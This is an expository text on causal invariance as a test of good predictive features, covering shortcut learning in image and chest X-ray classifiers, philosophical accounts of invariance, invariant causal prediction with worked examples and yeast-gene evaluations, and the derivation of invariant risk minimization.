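# Causal invariance as a test of good predictive features, and whether it can replace human judgment

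## The problem: features that predict but may be the wrong reasons

Causal invariance is a proposed test for the evidence a predictive model relies on. A predictive model is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, and estimates something about it, such as which animal the photograph shows. These programs learn whatever patterns in their training examples improve their predictions, including some that strike people as bad reasons, such as the grass behind a cow or the make of an X-ray machine. A pattern passes the test if it holds in the same way in every setting where someone collects data, whether or not people find it reasonable. The rationale is that the relation between a cause and its effect should be stable across settings, while patterns that arise by accident from how the data were collected should not. Some critics argue that a pattern that predicts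 well needs no further justification. Others argue that no statistical test can relieve people of deciding what counts as a good reason.

### Two cases

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard illustration of this problem as a thought experiment. People photograph cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts. A neural network trained on such photographs can do very well by classifying green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

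The story about cows and camels is based on an observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, that involved only cows. They gave photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so the background at each location hardly changes. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19 percent of new images from those locations and 41 percent of images from nine other locations. Cropping each image to the animal cut the error rates to 8 and 20 percent. The rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery outside the crop cannot explain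 the whole gap.

Image models have improved a lot since 2018 but still depend on context. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that suited them more or less well. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the match got worse, with accuracy 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the worst-matched pairs than on the best-matched ones. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that five families of current models score 5 to 11 points lower on objects, including cows, when they appear beside things they aren't usually seen with. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

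Bersch and colleagues also removed the object from each picture, filled in the hole, and asked six models to name what had been there. The models were right 13.3 percent of the time on average, compared with the 0.1 percent expected by chance with a thousand possible answers. Backgrounds are therefore real evidence about objects, and a classifier that ignores them loses some of that evidence.

The other case is medical. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect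 ranking scores 1. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined and 0.815 on the Indiana images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score is higher mostly because the two systems had very different pneumonia rates. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images were positive, against about 1 percent at NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 without using the X-rays at all.

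Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps of the image regions that mattered most showed that it used a metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. The token has become the best-known detail of the case, but the heat maps are from the hospital-identifying network and do not show that the pneumonia network used the token.

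Better evidence against the pneumonia network comes from training data in which the researchers set the pneumonia rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5 percent at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the higher score on the training hospitals is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as a clue.

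More recent X-ray models also have shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays without findings, and several current models then raised their estimates for other diseases too. Part of that rise may be justified, because radiologists who checked the edited images often saw an enlarged heart that the researchers had not asked for.

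What is wrong with these models is less obvious than it looks. The cow classifier makes mistakes on beaches, but it is unclear whether anything would be wrong with it if cows never left the pasture. The pneumonia network's weakness in Indiana is a fault for a buyer there, but someone who only wants to rank a mixed group of Mount Sinai and NIH patients gets a better ranking because of the hospital clue. A physician might still object that a diagnosis should depend on the patient's lungs, not on which hospital the patient was in.

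### Features, labels and causes

Understanding the dispute requires four terms, illustrated here with flu prediction. The *label* is the quantity to predict, in this case whether a person has flu. A *feature* is any quantity computed from the input that a model can use to predict the label, such as whether the person has a fever. An *environment* is a setting whose data has its own distribution. For example, a household that takes fever medicine at the first shiver and one that keeps none are different environments. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the records from all households, ignoring which household each came from, and chooses the rule with the smallest average error.

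A *structural equation model* is a set of equations, one per variable, for how each variable arises from its direct causes and from chance. Arjovsky and colleagues write each equation as

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Nᵢ)

where Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the variables that directly cause Xᵢ, and Nᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The arrow matters, because the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and not the reverse. For the household:

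- Contact ← noise
- Flu ← f(Contact, noise)
- Fever ← g(Flu, noise)

In this example, contact with an infected person is the *causal parent* of flu, a variable that directly causes the label. Fever is an *anti-causal feature*, an effect of the label. An *intervention* changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Fever medicine is an intervention on the third equation, because it lowers the fever without changing who catches flu.

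The direction of causation matters because a rule that predicts flu from one of its effects, such as fever, can fail when something else changes that effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 people have flu, and that 40 of those 50 have a fever, as do 5 of the other 50. Of the 55 people without a fever, 10 have flu, or 18 percent. If everyone then takes a medicine that eliminates fever, all 100 people are without a fever, and 50 percent of them have flu. The rule "no fever, so probably no flu" no longer works. A rule based on contact still does, because the medicine doesn't change how flu spreads.

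A good model can use the effects of what it predicts. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that machine learning often predicts causes from effects. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image from which a program must recover the digit. But the causal direction depends on what the label represents. A character in the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* objects that in most image data the label is an annotation, which a person produced by looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label.

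Anti-causal features can have more serious consequences in medicine. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model of medical images and text uses drains as a cue. The evidence is thin because the model's AUC was only slightly higher for patients with drains (0.840) than for those without (0.812), and the drain labels contain errors. They cite a much wider gap for an earlier network, which had an AUC of 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without. Zech and colleagues had warned that such a model could generalize well, since the treatment is common practice, but still miss patients who arrive at an emergency department without a drain.

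Another, simpler problem is that a feature can predict an outcome even if changing the feature would not change the outcome. The number of storks correlates with the human birth rate, and Schölkopf and colleagues grant that a good predictor of births might use it, but breeding more storks would not raise the birth rate.

### Four grounds for calling a correlation bad

In statistics, a correlation is *spurious* if neither variable causes the other, for example when a third variable causes both. Writers on invariance instead call a feature spurious if its relation to the label changes between environments, and the following chapters do the same. A correlation can be spurious in the first sense but not the second. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon affects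 both, so their correlation is spurious to a statistician, but it is stable, and a forecaster could use it to predict tides.

Bell and Wang wanted to know what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious". They searched an academic database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept the 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free copy. They took a random 200 of these, screened out irrelevant and poor papers to leave 49, and added 16 that those papers often cited. Both of them read and coded these 65 papers, and they identified four recurring reasons why researchers call a correlation bad. They then applied the four reasons to the 222 papers that passed screening from the remaining 513, bringing the total to 287. They found no reason that didn't fit one of the four.

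Their test case is the X-ray study, though they mistakenly describe the heat maps as coming from the pneumonia network. Their question about the study is still a good one, because each ground supports a different objection to a model that relies on the token.

| Ground | What it asks of a correlation | Papers (of 287) | Charge against the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to generalize | It holds on unseen data | 126 (44%) | It will go wrong at other hospitals |
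| Irrelevance | It bears on the task | 104 (36%) | The token has nothing to do with lungs |
| Harm | It does no social or ethical damage | 80 (28%) | Wrong diagnoses may injure patients |
| Unlikeness to human reasons | A person would use it for the same task | 53 (18%) | No physician diagnoses that way |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many papers give several grounds. Only 12 papers, or 4 percent, used a formal causal definition. People who complain about spurious correlations are using a causal term, but they rarely mean anything causal by it. The 4 percent figure probably understates interest in causation across machine learning, since the search terms favour papers on shortcuts and miss work on causal methods that uses other words.

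Bell and Wang argue that each of the four requires someone to make a decision. For relevance, someone has to choose the labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish, but none for anglers. A photograph of an angler holding up a tench therefore counts as a picture of a fish, and the angler counts as irrelevant, because of the list of labels rather than anything in the picture. Generalization needs a list of settings to generalize to, because no rule works on every conceivable distribution of data, but researchers seldom supply that list. A "natural" change of setting might mean photographs from another city or from another continent, and the same correlation can hold in one case but not the other.

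The grounds can also conflict. Abusive comments online mention minority groups disproportionately, and this correlation is stable. A filter that uses it will generalize in one respect, but it will also do harm by flagging innocent comments in which people mention that they are gay.

### Why look for a test that leaves people out

Part of the appeal of such a test is that models can detect patterns that people miss. Zech and colleagues trained another network to tell whether a Mount Sinai X-ray from a portable machine came from the wards or from the emergency department, and it classified 6,254 images without error. They worked out afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network that detects traces of a scanner that physicians overlook could presumably also detect overlooked traces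 of a disease. A reviewer who rejects every feature that makes no sense to a physician would lose those too. Image classifiers also use *non-robust features*, which predict the label on ordinary images even though a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can reverse them. The reviewer must also be able to list the features, but the pneumonia network had almost seven million parameters, and heat maps give only a rough idea of what drives its output.

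Human reasons are also a doubtful standard. Bell and Wang note that some findings about visual perception change substantially when psychologists repeat the studies in other societies, so there is no single answer to what a person would use. Many builders of medical systems want to outperform physicians, and some want a system because human decisions are biased. Requiring the system to use human-like reasons would work against both aims.

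Arjovsky and colleagues propose using the data to separate stable patterns from unstable ones. In their example, 80 percent of cow pictures might show a green pasture in one country and 90 percent in another. That difference is enough to mark the background as unstable, without anyone having to judge that grass isn't part of a cow. The method requires a record of where the data came from. Researchers usually shuffle their examples together before training, which destroys this information.

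Three views of this proposal are in play:

- Invariance decides. A feature is good if its relation to the label stays the same across environments, and bad if it does not. The hospital token fails because it goes with pneumonia at one hospital and not at the next, and data from several hospitals can reveal this to someone who knows nothing about lungs.
- Prediction is enough. A feature that improves accuracy where the model will be used is a good feature, whether or not it is causal, stable or intelligible. If the token misleads in Indiana, the remedy is to measure accuracy in Indiana.
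- Human judgment cannot be removed. Somebody has to choose which hospitals count as environments, what the label "pneumonia" records and which errors matter, and a test that runs on those choices inherits them.

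## Invariant causal prediction and the case for invariance

The idea that trustworthy relations survive change is older than machine learning. By the 1940s, economists had seen many simple formulas fit past data well and then fail on new data, and some asked what distinguishes a formula that will last. Philosophers later built an account of causation around a similar idea. Statisticians then turned it into a procedure that takes data from several environments and returns a list of causes.

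### Relations that survive change

The economist Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to illustrate the problem. Someone who runs speed tests on a flat, dry road can find an accurate formula linking the gas pedal's position to the car's top speed. The formula is good enough for driving on that road, but it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has very little *autonomy*, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot of autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others.

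Haavelmo considers all the structures that an economy might have, where a structure is a system of equations. He calls a relation more autonomous the more of these structures it holds in, weighted by some measure of their importance. A typical change of structure replaces one equation and leaves the others alone, which makes it an intervention in the sense of the previous chapter. The other equations still hold after the change. But a formula derived by combining several equations can fail when any one of them changes, even if it fit the data just as well before.

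A better fit does not protect against this. Haavelmo gave the example of a demand function, which uses a good's price, people's income and the cost of living to predict how much of the good they buy. If those three quantities moved along regular paths during the years on record, a formula of the same form with different coefficients may fit even better than the true one, but it fails as soon as the price leaves its path.

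Haavelmo thought that finding the autonomous relations takes intuition and factual knowledge as well as data, and called it "an art". A historical record only shows whether a relation lasted through the changes that happened, but autonomy also depends on whether it would last through other changes that could happen. Anyone who offers invariance as a test that needs no human judgment is claiming more than Haavelmo did. Data from several environments include some of the changes that an economist with a single history has to imagine, but not all of them.

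In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, the philosopher James Woodward (2000) made invariance the distinguishing feature of a causal relation. Woodward asked how sciences other than basic physics can explain anything, given that most of their generalizations have exceptions and so don't look like laws. Woodward argued that a generalization can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables in it. Invariance comes in degrees, because a generalization can hold under some interventions and fail under others. The ideal gas law qualifies because it correctly describes how the pressure of a gas would change if someone heated it at constant volume.

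The kind of change matters, because almost any regularity survives some changes. Woodward's example is the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes. It would still hold if Mars were somewhere else, but not if someone put a penny in the pocket. Similarly, a falling barometer goes with storms because air pressure affects both. If someone repeatedly fixed the barometer's dial at randomly chosen readings, its correlation with storms would disappear.

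Woodward defines an intervention with four conditions. Suppose that the question is whether a drug, X, helps patients recover, Y.

- The intervention changes X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- The claim under test implies that this change in X should change Y.
- The intervention affects Y only through X. A trial in which patients know that they are getting the drug fails here, because hope alone may help them recover.
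- The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y. A trial that gives the drug to the healthier patients fails here.

These conditions make no reference to people, and Woodward says explicitly that a natural process can meet them. Earlier theories of this type did depend on people. In Menzies and Price's 1993 version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the notion of a free action has a central role. Woodward's definition uses causal terms, so it can't explain causation to someone who has no causal concepts. It avoids a vicious circle because it refers to other causal relations and never to whether X causes Y.

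### Why the test seems to need no human standard

Invariance appeals to someone who wants to judge features without asking people mainly because it is a claim about probability distributions that data can refute. Two analysts who apply the same statistical test to the same records and the same list of features get the same result, even if they disagree about which features a reasonable model would use.

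The test's result can also differ from human judgment. Fever fails the test as a predictor of flu because fever medicine changes the relation between them, as in the household example of the previous chapter. Yet doctors ask about fever when they suspect flu, and most people would consider it an excellent reason for the diagnosis. An X-ray texture that no radiologist has ever noticed would pass if it had the same relation to pneumonia in every hospital.

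Another argument for causal invariance is that there is a reason to expect it to continue. If the process that produces the label is the same in a new hospital, the relation between the label and its direct causes will also be the same, however much the patients and machines differ. High accuracy on held-out data gives no such assurance, as the pneumonia network in the previous chapter showed. A later chapter discusses the separate question of whether stability also makes a feature a good *reason* for a decision.

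### The procedure

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). Researchers already knew that a causal model implies invariance. The new idea was to search for invariance to find the causes.

The method needs a table of data with a label Y, candidate variables X₁ to Xₚ, and a column that records which environment each row came from. Analysts do not have to know how the environments differ or which variables someone intervened on. The method has one assumption and two steps.

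1. **The assumption.** There is a set of variables, S*, such that in every environment *e*

   Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ in S*, εᵉ)

   where the function g is the same everywhere, and the noise εᵉ has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the variables in S*. The candidate variables themselves can have any distribution in any environment. Most of the paper deals with the linear case, in which Y is a constant plus a weighted sum of the variables in S* plus noise. In a structural equation model, the causal parents of Y satisfy the assumption if no environment intervenes on Y itself and no hidden variable affects both Y and its parents.

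2. **Test every set.** For each possible set of candidate variables, including the empty set, ICP tests the hypothesis that the relation between Y and that set is the same in all environments. In the faster of the paper's two versions, it fits one regression to the pooled data and looks at the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y. It then compares the residuals in each environment with those in the others, using a t-test for their means and an F-test for their variances. If they differ too much to be chance at a chosen significance level α, such as 5 percent, ICP rejects the set.

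3. **Intersect.** ICP returns the variables that appear in every set that passed. If the empty set passed, it returns nothing.

The guarantee is that the output contains no variable from outside S* with probability at least 1 − α:

P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is short. S* is invariant, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject S*, then S* is one of the sets ICP intersects, so the output can contain only variables in S*. This is also why ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tests. With ten candidate variables it tests 1,024 sets, but only rejecting S* can put a false cause in the output.

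The guarantee does not ensure that ICP finds every cause. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP returns no variables. With unlimited data, adding environments can only increase the number of causes ICP could find.

The proof also depends on having a valid test, which is hard to build when the relation isn't linear. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, studied tests that assume no particular shape for the relation. Two natural designs had false rejection rates of 49 and 100 percent when the intended rate was 5 percent, and the best design Patel found still rejected too often. The proof doesn't cover the output of such a test.

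The assumption can fail too, for example because of a hidden variable. Peters and colleagues argue that this is less dangerous than it seems. If no set is invariant, a powerful enough test rejects them all and ICP identifies no causes. They also show that if a wrong set is invariant, then under further conditions the output will still contain only direct or indirect causes of Y, with the usual probability.

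A more practical problem is that the number of sets to test doubles with every extra variable. With thousands of candidates, analysts first have to pick a short list using some other method, and ICP can't find a cause that isn't on it. For photographs there is no useful list of candidates, since single pixels mean little, so the model has to learn its features. Invariant risk minimization is an attempt to do this.

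### A worked example

Suppose that X₁ is the dose of virus that a person received, Y is the amount of virus in the body two days later, and X₂ is the reading of a test that measures Y with some error. All three are on scales where the average is zero, and the noise is normal:

- Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance w

X₁ is a causal parent of Y, and X₂ is an anti-causal feature. Write v for the variance of X₁. If we regress Y on each set of variables, the results are:

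- Empty set: there is nothing to regress on, and the variance of Y is v + 1.
- {X₁}: the coefficient is 1 and the residual variance is 1, whatever v and w are.
- {X₂}: the coefficient is the covariance of Y and X₂ divided by the variance of X₂, which is (v + 1)/(v + 1 + w).
- {X₁, X₂}: once we know X₁, the only unknown part of Y is its noise. X₂ − X₁ is that noise plus the measurement error, so the best guess for the noise is the fraction 1/(1 + w) of X₂ − X₁. The coefficients are therefore w/(1 + w) on X₁ and 1/(1 + w) on X₂.

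The table has the numbers for a first city and for two other cities that differ from it in one respect each.

| Set | First city (v = 1, w = 1) | Doses vary more (v = 4, w = 1) | Test is less precise (v = 1, w = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Variance of Y: 2 | Variance of Y: 5 | Variance of Y: 2 |
| {X₁} | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | Coefficient 1, residual variance 1 |
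| {X₂} | Coefficient 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | Coefficient 5/6, residual variance 5/6 | Coefficient 1/3, residual variance 4/3 |
| {X₁, X₂} | Coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Coefficients 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Coefficients 4/5 and 1/5, residual variance 4/5 |

Suppose we run ICP on the first city and the one where doses vary more. With enough data, ICP rejects the empty set because the variance of Y changes from 2 to 5, and it rejects {X₂} because the coefficient changes from 2/3 to 5/6. {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass. The only variable they share is X₁, so ICP correctly returns X₁.

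{X₁, X₂} passes even though X₂ is an effect of Y, because v doesn't appear in either coefficient. Invariance across these two cities is therefore not enough to show that X₂ is a cause, and the intersection excludes it. Excluding X₂ makes predictions of Y less accurate, because a rule that uses both variables has half the residual variance of a rule that uses X₁ alone.

Between the first city and the one where the test is less precise, the coefficient on X₂ changes whether or not X₁ is in the regression, so ICP rejects both sets that contain X₂. {X₁} passes again, but so does the empty set, because the variance of Y is 2 in both cities. These two sets share no variables, so ICP returns none. The data show that X₂ is an unreliable guide to Y, but they can't show that X₁ is a cause, because the distribution of Y didn't change between the cities and X₁ had no change to account for.

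With data from all three cities, {X₁} is the only set that passes. Patel proves more generally that when the environments vary enough, a set passes only if it contains every causal parent of the label and none of its effects.

### Simulated data and school records

Peters and colleagues first tried ICP on simulated data, where they knew the causes. They generated 1,000 data sets in each of 100 settings, all from random linear models with normal noise. ICP kept its rate of false causes at or below the intended 5 percent, while the rates of all the other methods reached 40 percent or more. But ICP was the best method for finding exactly the right set of causes in only 23 of the settings. LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from the shape of the noise, was best in 54. The simulations show that ICP works when its assumptions hold, but finding out how often they hold requires real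 data.

The paper's education study used records of 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools. The label was whether a pupil went on to get a bachelor's degree, and the 13 candidate variables included gender, race, test scores, family income and whether the parents had degrees. There was no experiment, so Peters and colleagues made two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance from the nearest four-year college, which was 10 miles. This split is legitimate if the label can't influence the variable that defines it, and distance meets that condition because it comes before the degree. They also had to assume that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree, which is open to question, since living near a college can make it cheaper by letting pupils stay at home.

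Of the 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 (about 19 percent) passed. The empty set did not, because pupils near a college and pupils far from one got degrees at different rates. For each variable, the researchers then combined the 90 percent confidence intervals from all the sets that passed, so a variable counted as a cause only if every one of those sets gave it a clear effect. Two variables qualified: a higher test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely. Both findings are plausible, but Peters and colleagues call them hard to verify and offer the study only as an illustration.

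### The yeast experiments

The gene study is a much better test, because it checks ICP's results against experiments. Its data cover the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. Peters and colleagues treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They took each gene in turn as the label and looked for other genes that cause its activity. To keep the search manageable, they used a standard prediction method to choose ten candidates per label and tested sets of at most three.

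When ICP returned gene A as a cause of gene B, they tested the claim on the strain without A, which they had kept out of the analysis. They counted the claim as correct if B's activity in that strain was in the top or bottom 1 percent of its range in ordinary yeast. This test doesn't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones, and about 9.2 percent of random pairs pass it.

Six of the eight ICP claims that could be checked were correct. Only one or two of each rival method's eight strongest claims were correct, which is no better than guessing. Peters and colleagues had discarded any label for which no set of variables fitted well. When they relaxed that rule, 9 of 21 ICP claims were correct with one way of choosing candidates and 8 of 17 with another, still several times the rate for random pairs.

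A later analysis of the same experiments, by Meinshausen and colleagues, seemed to confirm this. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) reports that in this analysis ICP's first five predictions were all correct, as were seven of its first nine. Bühlmann also notes that the method found only eight significant causal links in a network of 6,170 genes.

*Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (Long and Ha, 2021) gives a good reason to doubt these scores. The biologists who made the strains deleted genes that they already believed to regulate others, rather than genes chosen at random. Suppose two genes are closely correlated and a method ranks "A causes B" and "B causes A" equally high. If A is the regulator, the biologists probably deleted A and not B, so only the correct claim is checked against an experiment.

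Long and Ha found this pattern when they ran ICP themselves. Eight of its ten highest-ranked checkable claims were correct. For seven of those eight, ICP also ranked the reverse claim in its top 800, out of tens of millions of pairs. In each of those seven cases, no one had run the experiment to test that reverse claim. The top-ranked claim was that gene YLL019C affects YLL020C, and its reverse ranked third.

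Yeast genes are named by their order on the chromosome, so we can tell from the names that the same seven pairs are all neighbours or near neighbours. This may be another problem, because deleting a gene can damage the one beside it. Such damage would make a prediction count as correct here, but it isn't the sort of regulation biologists hope to discover.

Long and Ha then scored only the pairs in which the biologists had deleted both genes. All the methods did worse, and ICP came last of four, behind Lasso, an ordinary regression method that selects a few good predictors whether or not they are causes. This comparison also has a weakness, because it tests only one of ICP's ten highest-confidence claims.

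Long and Ha also simulated experiments of the same size, with no bias in the choice of deletions. When the label's effects were much more strongly correlated with it than its causes were, Lasso never ranked a true cause first. ICP did about as well as shuffling the variables that Lasso had selected, but it usually returned nothing, and in those cases Long and Ha used the shuffled ranking as its result. This is evidence that ICP finds very little with this amount of data, not that its guarantee fails.

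Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) also found that ICP misses many real effects. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, they compared ICP with their own method on a newer version of the yeast data with 262 ordinary samples. Their method gives each variable a probability of belonging to the invariant set instead of intersecting all the sets that pass. ICP had the second-highest share of correct claims among the methods tested, after theirs, but it found the smallest share of the real effects. It made 67 correct claims, compared with 371 for their method. They scored every claim that an existing experiment could check, so the bias that Long and Ha describe may have raised both methods' accuracy.

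Their simulations suggest that the yeast data have too few environments for ICP. With ten candidate variables and 20 environments, ICP almost always found exactly the right set, but with only a few environments it usually returned nothing. With 450 candidates, another method had to make a short list first. ICP then almost never found the right set, even with 40 environments, mainly because the short list had left out some of the variables in that set.

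## Invariant risk minimization and its relatives

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) can't usefully choose among the pixels of a photograph, because a cow's ear can appear at any of them. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the objects in front of the camera, not between pixels, so no set of pixels could be the set of causes that ICP looks for. Text has a similar problem, because what a word indicates about the label depends on the words around it. The search would also never finish, since even for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, the number of sets to test has 237 digits.

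Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also uses invariance, but it learns its features instead of picking them from a list. It trains a model, usually a neural network, to compute features for which the same prediction rule is best in every environment.

### The objective

IRM divides the model into two parts. The representation, Φ (phi), computes features from the input X. The classifier, w, turns those features into a prediction. The whole model, w∘Φ, applies Φ and then w. The *risk* Rᵉ(w∘Φ) is the model's average error on data from environment e, for instance the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. The objective is:

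minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

Here Σₑ sums the risks over the training environments, and w̄ stands for any classifier that could replace w. The first line alone is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint holds if, with Φ fixed, the same classifier is best in every environment. Fever fails this test as a feature for predicting flu, because no single classifier is best for both households that take fever medicine and households that don't.

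For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the best prediction is the average label among examples with the same features. The constraint then means that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h]

is the same in any two environments for every feature value h that occurs in both. This is a weaker condition than ICP's, which also requires the noise around that average to have the same distribution everywhere.

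IRM can expose a feature like the metal token in the X-ray case only if some of its values occur in more than one environment. Suppose each hospital uses its own form of the token, and the model's only feature is which token appears. A classifier that predicts each hospital's pneumonia rate from its token is then optimal at both hospitals, so the token passes the invariance test.

A representation that outputs the same number for every input can also pass if the average label doesn't change between environments. It is useless for prediction, so the first line of the objective is there to rule it out.

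### A worked example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with three equations:

- X₁ ← noise of variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise of variance 1

This example has the same structure as the virus example in the previous chapter, where X₁ was the dose, Y the amount of virus in the body, and X₂ a test reading, but σ² now sets both the spread of the doses and the noise in Y. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table shows the best linear rule for each choice of features.

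| Features | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Coefficient 1, mean squared error 10 | Coefficient 1, mean squared error 20 |
| X₂ | Coefficient 20/21, mean squared error 20/21 | Coefficient 40/41, mean squared error 40/41 |
| X₁ and X₂ | Coefficients 1/11 and 10/11, mean squared error 10/11 | Coefficients 1/21 and 20/21, mean squared error 20/21 |

The coefficients in the last row are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, by the same reasoning as in the virus example.

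Only the rule based on X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both environments, but ERM mostly relies on X₂. If we pool equal amounts of data from the two environments, the best coefficients are 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. This rule has a mean squared error of about 0.94, compared with 15 for X₁ alone. More data from these environments won't make ERM switch to X₁ alone, because the pooled rule is the most accurate one for them.

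The pooled rule does badly in other environments. If σ² falls to 0.01, its error is 0.88, compared with 0.01 for the rule based on X₁. Arjovsky and colleagues also imagine an environment in which X₂ is always one million. The pooled rule then predicts values around 937,500, while the X₁ rule is unaffected. Their goal is to minimize the highest risk over all environments that such changes could produce, and the X₁ rule is the only one whose highest risk is finite.

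Minimizing the largest error across the training environments doesn't solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to reweighting the environments and pooling their data. In this example, any weighting gives X₂ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21.

ICP doesn't suit the example either, because it compares the variances of residuals. The residual of the true cause, Y − X₁, has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP rejects {X₁}. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of Y doubles from 20 to 40. But after a pooled regression on X₂ alone, the residual variances are 0.957 and 0.978. With a thousand records per environment, an F-test would usually miss a difference this small. {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} would then both pass, and ICP would return X₂, which is an effect of Y. With far more data, it would reject every set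 and return nothing. ICP's guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes that the noise in Y is the same in every environment. IRM only requires the average of Y given X₁ to stay the same, as it does in this example.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The IRM objective is hard to optimize because each constraint is itself a minimization problem that changes with Φ. Training a neural network requires a single smooth quantity that can be lowered in small steps. Arjovsky and colleagues convert the objective into such a quantity in four stages.

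1. They replace each constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from the best classifier for environment e. A number λ (lambda), zero or higher, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction error.
2. They choose the penalty. The obvious choice is the distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, but it behaves badly. Suppose Φ outputs X₁ and c times X₂, and w uses only the first of these. The invariant solution is c = 0. As c shrinks, the environment's best classifier makes up for it with a larger coefficient, which reaches 91 when c = 0.01 and σ² = 10. The distance therefore explodes near the solution and drops to zero only at the solution itself. They instead measure how far w is from satisfying the equations that define a least-squares fit. In this case that penalty is 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other, so it falls smoothly to zero.
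3. They fix w. Otherwise training could shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which lowers the penalty without changing a single prediction. For linear models, they prove that it is enough for Φ to output one number, the prediction itself, and for w to be the number 1.0.
4. They extend the penalty to other losses. For squared error, it is proportional to the squared gradient of the risk with respect to w, and that gradient exists for any differentiable loss.

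The result is IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇w|w=1.0 Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, here the rate at which the risk changes as w moves away from 1.0. The number w scales every prediction up or down. If changing w would reduce the error in some environment, the gradient there isn't zero and the model is penalized.

In the worked example, the gradient for the X₁ rule is zero in both environments. For the pooled rule it is about 0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20, so its predictions are slightly too large in one environment and slightly too small in the other. These errors cancel in the pooled data, so ERM does not correct them. The only linear rules with zero penalty in both environments are predicting X₁ and always predicting zero. Predicting X₁ has the lower error, so IRMv1 approaches that rule as λ grows.

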